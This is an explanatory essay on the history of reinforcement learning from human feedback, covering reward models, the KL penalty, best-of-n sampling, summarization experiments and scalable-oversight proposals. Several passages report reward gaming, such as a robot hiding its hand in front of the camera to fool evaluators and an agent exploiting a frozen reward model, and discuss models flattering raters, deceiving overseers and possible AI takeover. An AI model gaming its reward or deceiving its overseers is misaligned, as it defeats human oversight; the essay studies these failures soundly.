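# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2019–2023, as a precedent for rubric rewards

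## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what problem did it solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model using human preferences. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories used RLHF to train language models to summarize, follow instructions and hold a conversation.

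In soft tasks, a reader can judge one output better or worse than another, but no program can check it. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every output the model tries. In an Atari game, the score can serve as that reward, but a summary of a Reddit post has no score, and asking a person to judge every output costs too much. A single training run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used two million outputs. RLHF makes it possible to reward every output in a run of that size with only thousands of human judgments.

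### Imitation and word overlap

Before RLHF, developers usually trained models on soft tasks by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to example answers, usually written by people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways in which this objective differs from answer quality. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing weak examples along with good ones. Finally, when the model writes on its own, it has to continue partial texts unlike those in its training data, and its writing can degrade.

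On a standard collection of news articles, Stiennon's raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary that models were supposed to imitate. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore do worse with these raters than one that copied the first three sentences. The researchers checked 20 cases in which the raters had favoured the opening sentences by a wide margin, and in 10 of them the reference contained information that was not in the article.

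General-purpose models had a related problem, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The models were trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers can add demonstrations of good answers, but these are expensive, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to demonstrate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

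The other substitute for judgment was an automatic metric. The usual metric for summaries, ROUGE, measures how many words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference. If only single words are counted, "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant" are identical. Researchers had nonetheless used ROUGE as a reward for years, along with BLEU, a similar metric for translation. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score in a pair was the one their raters preferred. The agreement was about 57% for pairs from models trained by imitation. It fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked early and well below the level reached with a learned reward.

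### Rewards learned from short clips

The method that replaced these substitutes came from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function that would explain the choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize that reward. These processes ran at the same time, so new clips kept coming from the agent's current behaviour.

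Christiano and colleagues credit a long line of work on learning from ratings and rankings, some of which took the same basic approach to much smaller problems. Their contribution was to scale it up. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to define a backflip. DeepMind (2017) stressed this advantage when announcing the work, because a goal that is even slightly wrong can lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

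The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, and Ziegler and colleagues later found the same for text. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The learned reward captured only part of the game, and the agent maximized that part. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post on the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled its evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera.

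### The pipeline for language models

Ziegler and colleagues moved the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used 5,000 human choices to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues then used the method to train models whose summaries raters preferred to the human-written references. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a wide range of instructions to produce the InstructGPT models, and their sequence of steps became standard.

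Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters compare them by picking the best or ranking them. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this.

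The comparisons train a reward model, typically a copy of a language model whose final layer now puts out a single number. Write r(x, y) for its score for answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, researchers borrowed a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

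P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the chosen answer is ahead by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If the two answers tie it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer is behind by 2 points it is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore pull hardest on the reward model's parameters. (Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, because people slip even when the difference is obvious.)

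The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. A score therefore predicts only how an answer would compare with another answer to the same prompt, and both may be bad. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues count this among the method's statistical weaknesses, because real raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

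In the last stage, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in many small steps and limits how much each one can change it. This stage needs no new human labels, but it takes a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

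### What the KL penalty does

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The fraction is the policy's probability of writing this answer divided by the starting model's. If the policy is a hundred times more likely to write it and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points, so the reward model has to give the answer at least that many points to offset the penalty. The logarithm of the fraction, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

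Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent. The Pong agent shows what can happen outside the reward model's training data. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because raters judged only style.

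How strongly it binds depends on β. The policy that maximizes this reward has a known form, which PPO only approximates:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal result of RLHF is the starting model with its answers reweighted. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. An answer that the starting model had no chance of writing keeps a probability of zero, however well it would score.

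To make the reward model's scores more accurate, which the penalty does not do, researchers can repeat the second step by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop, though most of their comparisons came from models that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

### Best-of-n sampling

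A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning, by drawing n answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, avoids the computation needed for reinforcement learning but takes n attempts for every delivered answer. Stiennon and colleagues, who tried n as high as 2,048, found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

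One can work out how far best-of-n moves. Rank every possible answer by u, the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. A single random answer has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which crowds toward 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the answers that best-of-n selects, and it comes to

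KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The logarithm grows slowly, so even n = 2,048 gives only 6.6 nats.

This formula is an upper bound, though papers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way. The derivation above assumes that the same answer hardly ever turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs. Always picking the better output moves that model by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula keeps growing with n. For long answers and moderate n, the formula should be close. Beirami and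 colleagues also proved that the best of n beats a fresh answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, and whether people would agree with them depends on the reward model.

### From preference scores to rubrics

More recent training often uses verifiable rewards instead of a preference model where possible. A verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether a final answer in mathematics matches the correct one or whether software passes a test. These rewards contain little noise, but as Liu and colleagues note, they apply only where an objective check exists, and they miss qualities like helpfulness and tone. Much of the progress with them has been in reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out extended reasoning before they answer. These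 models have been publicly available since September 2024.

Rubric rewards are an attempt to use reinforcement learning on soft tasks again. A language model, the grader, marks each answer against a written list of criteria, and the marks become the reward. As in RLHF, the policy is trained to raise a model's score because no program can make the judgment. Several years of published results on RLHF show how far this approach can go and what goes wrong. Most of them concern reward models that output a number without written reasoning, while a grader today can read the criteria and work through the answer before scoring it, so it is an open question how much of the earlier record still applies.

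## What did researchers expect of it before 2024?

Before 2024, people hoped for several things from RLHF. The modest hope was that it would work on any task where people can tell a better output from a worse one. Some researchers also expected it to make models more capable at hard tasks, including ones their trainers could not do themselves. In the most ambitious proposals, models would help the raters, so that people could train systems on work too long or technical to judge alone. Achieving one of these would not imply achieving the others, since a model can become far more pleasant to talk to without getting better at mathematics.

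### Any task that people can compare

The general argument is older than the experiments with language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues wanted to find a way to make AI systems act as their users intend, which researchers call alignment. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, and Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on backflips and Atari games. The group proposed extending that paper's method, which they called reward modeling, to much more complex and general tasks.

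Leike and colleagues' proposal assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. They reasoned that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The proposal also assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted that checking a yes-or-no answer may be as hard as working it out, but that checking becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. They called the proposal a research direction and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that was sure to work.

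Ziegler and colleagues turned to language because people often express complicated values in words. They believed that reward learning for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". A year later Stiennon and colleagues made the broadest claim, that the method could apply to any task where people can compare samples, including dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music. They also thought reward modeling would scale better to tasks where a good demonstration takes rare skill or a lot of time. They had not tested this, because their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of raters' time and they could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations to train a baseline model.

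By August 2022 the broad claim had commercial support. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The fine-tuning took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike, by then at OpenAI, and his two co-authors concluded that plenty of easy progress remained. They also mentioned that some customers found the tuned models much less creative, which OpenAI had not realized from public benchmarks.

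A testable version of the claim is that, on a new soft task, people should prefer an RLHF model's outputs to those of a model trained on demonstrations that cost about as much to collect as the human feedback. It also matters who judges. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it. A good result from those raters proves only that the model has learned to satisfy them, perhaps by exploiting quirks in how they work.

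### Better performance on hard tasks

Leike and colleagues concluded that if judging is easier than doing, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. A system trained by imitation is rarely much better than the people it imitates, except in speed and consistency, and those people need to know roughly the best way to do the task, while a rater only has to recognize a good result. As an example of a creative solution, Leike and colleagues gave move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and no human would have recommended.

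The AlphaGo example makes the case look easier than it is. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaGo could learn from winning even if nobody recognized its best moves as good. On a soft task, a rater who doesn't see why an unusual answer is good will mark it down, and training will make such answers rarer.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, nevertheless expected a great deal from human feedback. She was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a very different future through an explosion in science and technology. The most straightforward route she could imagine was to train one powerful network with human feedback on many challenging tasks at once, from software development to novel-writing. She thought this might need very little innovation in techniques. She also argued that this path would likely end in AI systems taking over unless developers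 took specific countermeasures, and she did not recommend it.

In 2021 Cotra had described a more limited role for feedback, which was to draw out knowledge that a model already has. GPT-3 had trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and she suspected that it could give better health advice than people on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The ideal result of RLHF is consistent with this view, because it is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Reweighting could still matter a great deal in practice if it turned a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts into its usual answer.

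Researchers can use problems with checkable answers to test whether human feedback only draws out a model's existing ability or adds to it. In either case, an RLHF model should solve more problems on its first attempt than the model it started from. If feedback only draws out existing ability, the starting model should find most of the same solutions when given many attempts. If feedback adds ability, the RLHF model should solve problems that the starting model still misses after many attempts.

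Christiano (2023), who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, thought that people overestimated its practical effect. In his view, imitation learning worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. He wrote this in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commenter disagreed and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which the commenter estimated had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

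Christiano replied that RLHF had made a real but modest difference in the comparisons he had seen between two successive OpenAI models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF. He attributed ChatGPT's success to training for conversation, easy access, and a public that had not noticed how good the earlier models were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. ChatGPT's popularity cannot settle the argument, because all of these things changed at once. A fair test must compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks, starting from the same model.

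### Raters with help from models

Stiennon and colleagues, who were among RLHF's developers, were particularly interested in extending human feedback to outputs that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training models to help with the evaluation. By 2022 OpenAI was calling RLHF's assumption of accurate human evaluation a "fundamental limitation". Most of its customers' requests were easy enough to judge, but finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper is harder. OpenAI expected to build on RLHF but did not expect it to be sufficient to align artificial general intelligence.

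The main proposal was recursive reward modeling, from the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues. A user first trains an assistant, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling on tasks that the user can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second system, A₂, which learns from those judgments, and the procedure repeats. For example, a user training a model to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read a whole novel for each judgment, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant on them with ordinary reward modeling.

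The group supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. With known methods, it can take exponential time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Ordinary reward modeling has a similar structure, in which the system proposes an output x and the user checks whether some condition φ(x) holds. With one level of assistance, the problem becomes

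find an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y.

If x is a research paper and y is an objection to it, the user no longer has to find the flaws, only to judge whether the paper survives the assistant's objection. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", which in formal logic reaches a wider class of problems. The analogy assumes that the assistant finds the objection that matters and that the user judges it correctly. It also applies less well to novels, because readers do not share one criterion φ for judging them.

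Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate from level to level. If each level kept 95% of the reliability of the one below and nothing corrected the losses, about 60% would remain after ten levels. They suggested that using several assistants, or training some of them to look for errors, might dampen mistakes instead. They also warned that the user has to assess every aspect of the task, because the next system might push a neglected aspect in any direction. A rubric that omits a criterion carries the same risk.

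Iterated amplification, a more general scheme, also breaks hard problems into easier ones. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, a system might ask for the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long people store them. It combines the answers, and a new model can then learn to give the result directly. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two players argue about a question and a human judge picks the one who made the most true and useful statements. Debate works only if telling the truth is easier than lying. Early experiments with images of handwritten digits were promising, but Leike and colleagues wanted evidence from claims that are hard to fact-check. They also asked whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception.

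In 2022 OpenAI was mainly following the recursive proposal. It had trained models to summarize chapters so that people could judge summaries of whole books, to find supporting quotations on the web, and to write critiques of their own outputs. It acknowledged that this kind of assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assisting model. It eventually wanted AI systems to do almost all alignment research while people reviewed the results. That plan depended heavily on the assumption that evaluating research is much easier than producing it.

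Cotra's 2021 proposal included a way to test assisted judgment, which she called sandwiching. It needs a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, experts first train the model to translate between English and French. Then people fluent in only one of the languages try to train it to the same standard, with help from models or by dividing up the work. Comparing the two versions shows how close the second group got. For the assisted-rater claim to hold, people with help should agree with experts more often than people without it, and a model trained on their judgments should come closer to the experts' version. Summarization had not tested this because, as Cotra pointed out, Stiennon's models wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had, but not summaries beyond what the raters could evaluate.

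### Doubts about the reward and the raters

Many of the doubts came from people who had worked on the method. Leike and colleagues wrote that reward gaming, in which a system finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers had frozen a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. In the same line of work, learned rewards tracked the true score well in games like Beamrider and Q*bert but badly in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. A better reward model could in principle close any loophole, and people could keep giving feedback during training to catch new ones, but Leike and colleagues considered it an open question whether this would be enough in practice. If the doubt is right,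 optimizing harder against a fixed reward model should eventually make outputs worse while their scores keep improving.

Researchers had some hope that a reward model that took instructions in ordinary words might generalize in ways people find easier to predict. It might also receive fewer unfamiliar inputs, if its training covered the space of possible paragraphs densely enough. This reasoning is an early version of an argument for rubrics.

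Even a perfect reward model would not help if the raters were wrong, since it would predict their mistakes too. OpenAI worried that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Critics of Cotra's proposal argued more forcefully that training on human approval produces things that look good to supervisors, and that people who measure a project's success only by human approval will not notice the problem. Sandwiching partly answers this objection because the experts provide a separate check, but only where experts exist and can judge the task. If the objection is right, raters will approve of more wrong answers after training than before, even if they approve of more answers overall.

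Others expected the models to lose variety. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that its developers had over-trained to produce positive text. The model ended up treating wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt. The customers who found InstructGPT less creative may have noticed a much milder form of the same problem.

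Some people in AI safety thought research on RLHF did more harm than good, because it hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable and because it hid the symptoms of deeper problems. Christiano answered that researchers could still study those problems in models trained without RLHF, or with deliberately weak raters. He thought people could make reasonable arguments about how the basic method would eventually fail, but would learn more by building and studying it. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to had thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

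He had never expected the simple version to be enough. Judging the consequences of an action is hard, and a system might behave well until it could do harm faster than anyone could correct it. He thought existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not show that it was 90% likely rather than 50%. Experiments on summaries and chat assistants have little bearing on that question.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, surveyed the difficulties in July 2023, when RLHF was already a key part of training GPT-4 and Claude. They noted that researchers in safety, ethics and human-computer interaction had been demonstrating many of the problems for years. The distinction in their title suggests that open problems should shrink as raters improve and reward models get larger, while fundamental limitations should persist and require developers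 to use other safeguards alongside RLHF. Casper and colleagues recommended combining safeguards in either case. They also wanted companies to disclose training details that might indicate risks, so that outsiders could hold the companies to account.

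## What did it achieve in summarization?

OpenAI trained summarizers on human preferences in 2019 and again in 2020. The 2019 models learned to copy sentences out of the source text, and raters approved of the results. In 2020, OpenAI used larger models and supervised the raters closely, and the raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people.

### The smart copiers

Ziegler and colleagues began with their style tasks, which turned out to be easy. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and training on 20,000 of these choices worked no better than training on the 5,000 that had produced the 86% preference for the tuned model. The researchers also trained a model to score highly on a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases, so a few thousand human judgments provided a better reward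 signal than a plausible automatic substitute.

Summaries were harder. The researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts that came with a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), the poster's own short summary. They collected 60,000 four-way choices, continuing during training so that raters saw the current policy's output. When the alternative was the first three sentences of the text, raters chose the trained model's summary only 45% of the time for Reddit posts and 40% for news articles. On Reddit posts, they preferred the trained model's summaries to the untuned model's 96% of the time, to those of a model fine-tuned on the TL;DRs 97% of the time, and to the TL;DRs themselves 96% of the time.

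The models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences but varied which ones. On news articles, the model's summary started with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only about 1% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The researchers could not attribute this selectivity to human feedback, because the untuned model also skipped such openings.

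They also checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Training | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
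| Human feedback only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |

Copying had an advantage because a sentence taken whole from an article usually stays true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one.

### Why the raters rewarded copying

Raters had instructions to mark down information that was not in the text, but the instructions did not cover copying. The untuned model sometimes copied from the text, and those summaries were accurate. Raters chose them, and training made copying more common.

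That explains how the copying started, but not why raters almost always preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the raters, writing in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that the raters were saving time, since copied sentences are quick to spot and a rater who always picked them could work very quickly.

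The agreement rates fit this suspicion, though the paper reports them inconsistently. Choosing at random among four samples would produce 25% agreement, and two of the paper's authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that authors and raters agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. The appendix lists those same figures as agreement between raters, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and raters. In either version, the raters were far from doing the task as the authors understood it. If the appendix is right, raters agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the authors, as one would expect if many of them shared a shortcut, but the margins of error (2 points between raters, 5 between authors and raters) are too wide to be sure.

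Collecting more choices from raters would not have fixed a shortcut that most of them shared. With enough data, a reward model averages out random mistakes, but it learns a shared habit as if it were a preference.

Collecting choices during training made the shortcut harder to catch. The labelling company, Scale AI, typically had about 30 minutes to return each choice, and by the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. The task was also hard for honest raters. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a person may be able to tell whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but still struggle to choose between four summaries that each fail in a different way. They suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst might still agree that both problems are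 real. Rubrics also break an overall judgment into narrower ones, although someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

### Repairing the labels

Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting judgments during training and instead sent raters a large batch of summaries, retrained the models on all the judgments collected so far, and repeated the cycle. This left time to check the work. Raters now compared two summaries instead of four and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because knowing the post makes it easy to read an ambiguous summary too charitably.

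According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so working faster no longer earned them more. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls, and tracked how often the contractors' judgments agreed with their own. They had also spent considerable time reading summaries to work out what they meant by a good one.

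On one subset of the data, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole training set the figure was 73%. These rates are far higher than those from 2019, partly because raters chose between two summaries instead of four, which raises chance agreement from 25% to 50%. A rough correction is to measure how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement each rate covers. The 2019 raters' 38% to 46% covers 17% to 28% of that distance, while the 2020 raters' 73% to 77% covers 46% to 54%, about as much as agreement among the 2019 authors did. The improvement looks real, though the comparison is only rough because the summaries also differed.

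The models trained on human feedback copied less than the pretrained models did, as measured by the word pairs that a summary shares with its source.

It is unclear how much of this came from better labels, because the researchers changed several other things at once. Their models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in 2019, and they began reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to imitate the TL;DRs. In 2019, starting from such a model had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even with the old raters. The resulting summaries were mostly inaccurate, but a larger model might have paraphrased more reliably. In the reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one anonymous reviewer asked for the 2019 method as a baseline and was not persuaded that a close relationship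 with raters counted as a contribution.

The raters still probably mattered a great deal. In 2019 they chose the pure copier over the paraphrasing model 80% of the time on Reddit posts. A larger model trained on those choices would also have been rewarded for copying, and might have learned to do it more effectively.

### What raters preferred in the new summaries

In the main test, raters compared each model's summary with the original poster's TL;DR. They preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. If both results lie on the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use, raters comparing the two models directly would have chosen the smaller one about two times in three.

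The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at 70%, but raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowers the figure to about 65%, so length explains roughly a quarter of the model's lead over an even split.

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary includes) and overall quality. The models trained on feedback beat the supervised models on all four scales, and coverage improved the most. Comparisons could plausibly teach coverage because a reader who has just seen the post can tell when a summary leaves out the question the poster wanted answered, while imitation gives that question no extra weight. Longer summaries also have more room for important points, so the increase in length probably explains some of the gain in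 coverage.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for Reddit users' TL;DRs and 20% for a supervised model of the same size. OpenAI still thought its models had probably not reached human level. Reddit users write TL;DRs quickly and without pay, so a careful writer could presumably do much better, and the models' summaries still contained some made-up information.

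The repair also relied on the researchers being entitled to decide what a good summary was, which OpenAI considered fairly straightforward. For tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, OpenAI thought that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard and that the people affected should help define what is good.

### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues tested the models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. Models that had learned only what raters like in a Reddit summary should have done badly on them. The models had read news during pretraining, but all the human feedback was on summaries of Reddit posts.

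The models trained with human feedback wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news summaries. This made direct comparison difficult, so raters scored each summary separately from 1 to 7. After adjusting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored higher than the human-written references. Without the adjustment, it still did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, so some of what it had learned about good summaries had carried over to news.

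The first three sentences of the article still scored highest. One of the NeurIPS reviewers put the gap at between half a point and a point, and wondered whether the models were ineffective on news or the dataset was flawed. The dataset did have flaws, as Stiennon and colleagues had found unsupported information in many of the references that raters disliked. News articles also usually put the main facts first, so their opening sentences are often a decent summary. The better-trained raters thus shared one of the preferences that had looked like carelessness in 2019, though the earlier raters may have been taking a shortcut.

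One reviewer thought the transfer results suggested that preferences carry over to new material better than examples do, while another took the same results to mean that a model still needs tuning on the new kind of text.

### Why ROUGE was no substitute

One reviewer objected that training on ROUGE, the word-overlap score, might have worked just as well without the human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found good evidence against this: when they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than when they used their reward model. But they tested this with best-of-n sampling and did not train a policy on ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulus and colleagues, who did train on ROUGE and concluded that it could make a model worse.

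The 2019 results show that raters should not automatically be trusted over ROUGE when the two disagree. Of the models Ziegler and colleagues trained, the one given supervised fine-tuning and then human feedback had the best ROUGE scores, but raters strongly preferred one that copied from the source text. The copying model was far more accurate but barely summarized in its own words. Neither ranking reliably showed which model summarized better, because ROUGE did not detect the false statements in the other model's paraphrases and the raters did not mind the copying.

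### The cost, and the missing baseline

The 2020 study used about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and training the larger policy took 320 GPU-days. A reviewer noted that this covered only a single run, and that the team had presumably needed many during development. OpenAI argued that human feedback was still more cost-effective than a larger model, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it had beaten a supervised model with 12 billion. That argument is fair for computing, but it leaves out the raters' wages.

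The supervised models learned from more than 100,000 TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while the models trained on feedback also learned from thousands of hours of judgments by paid, supervised contractors. The comparison therefore combines the effects of better information about what the researchers wanted and a better way of using it. Separating these effects would require a baseline that the researchers could not afford, a model trained on summaries written by the same contractors.

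It is hard to guess how many demonstrations the same budget would have bought. If writing a good summary takes three times as long as comparing two, the answer is about 22,000. That is fewer than the TL;DRs but well above the roughly 13,000 prompts used in InstructGPT's supervised stage. Each demonstration would also have shown what full coverage looks like. If Christiano is right that imitation works nearly as well, the gap between the two methods would be small. Ziegler and colleagues had given a reason to expect a larger gap, since raters see the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and human-written examples never contain them.

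*Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares ways of dividing a fixed annotation budget between supervised and preference-based fine-tuning, using models under 10 billion parameters. For summarization, it reuses the Reddit TL;DRs as demonstrations and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons as preferences. The study assigns a price to both kinds of data, but because Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, it doesn't show how well a model would summarize after imitating trained, well-paid writers.

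## Did it make models better at hard tasks?

In 2021, OpenAI applied human feedback to summarizing whole novels and to answering open-ended questions by searching the web, both much harder than summarizing a Reddit post. In both projects, training on feedback worked better than training by imitation, although the book summaries were still well below human ones on average. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, researchers trained reward models on correctness instead of preference. Later reasoning models were mostly trained without a reward model on such problems.

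### Summaries of whole books

A rater would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times as much per judgment as their own method. In their method, a simple program cuts the book into passages and a model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until a single summary covers the book. Raters compare each summary only with the text the model had to work from, which is a passage of the book at the lowest level and a series of model-written summaries above that. Leike and colleagues had proposed this kind of help for raters three years earlier, also with a novel as their example.

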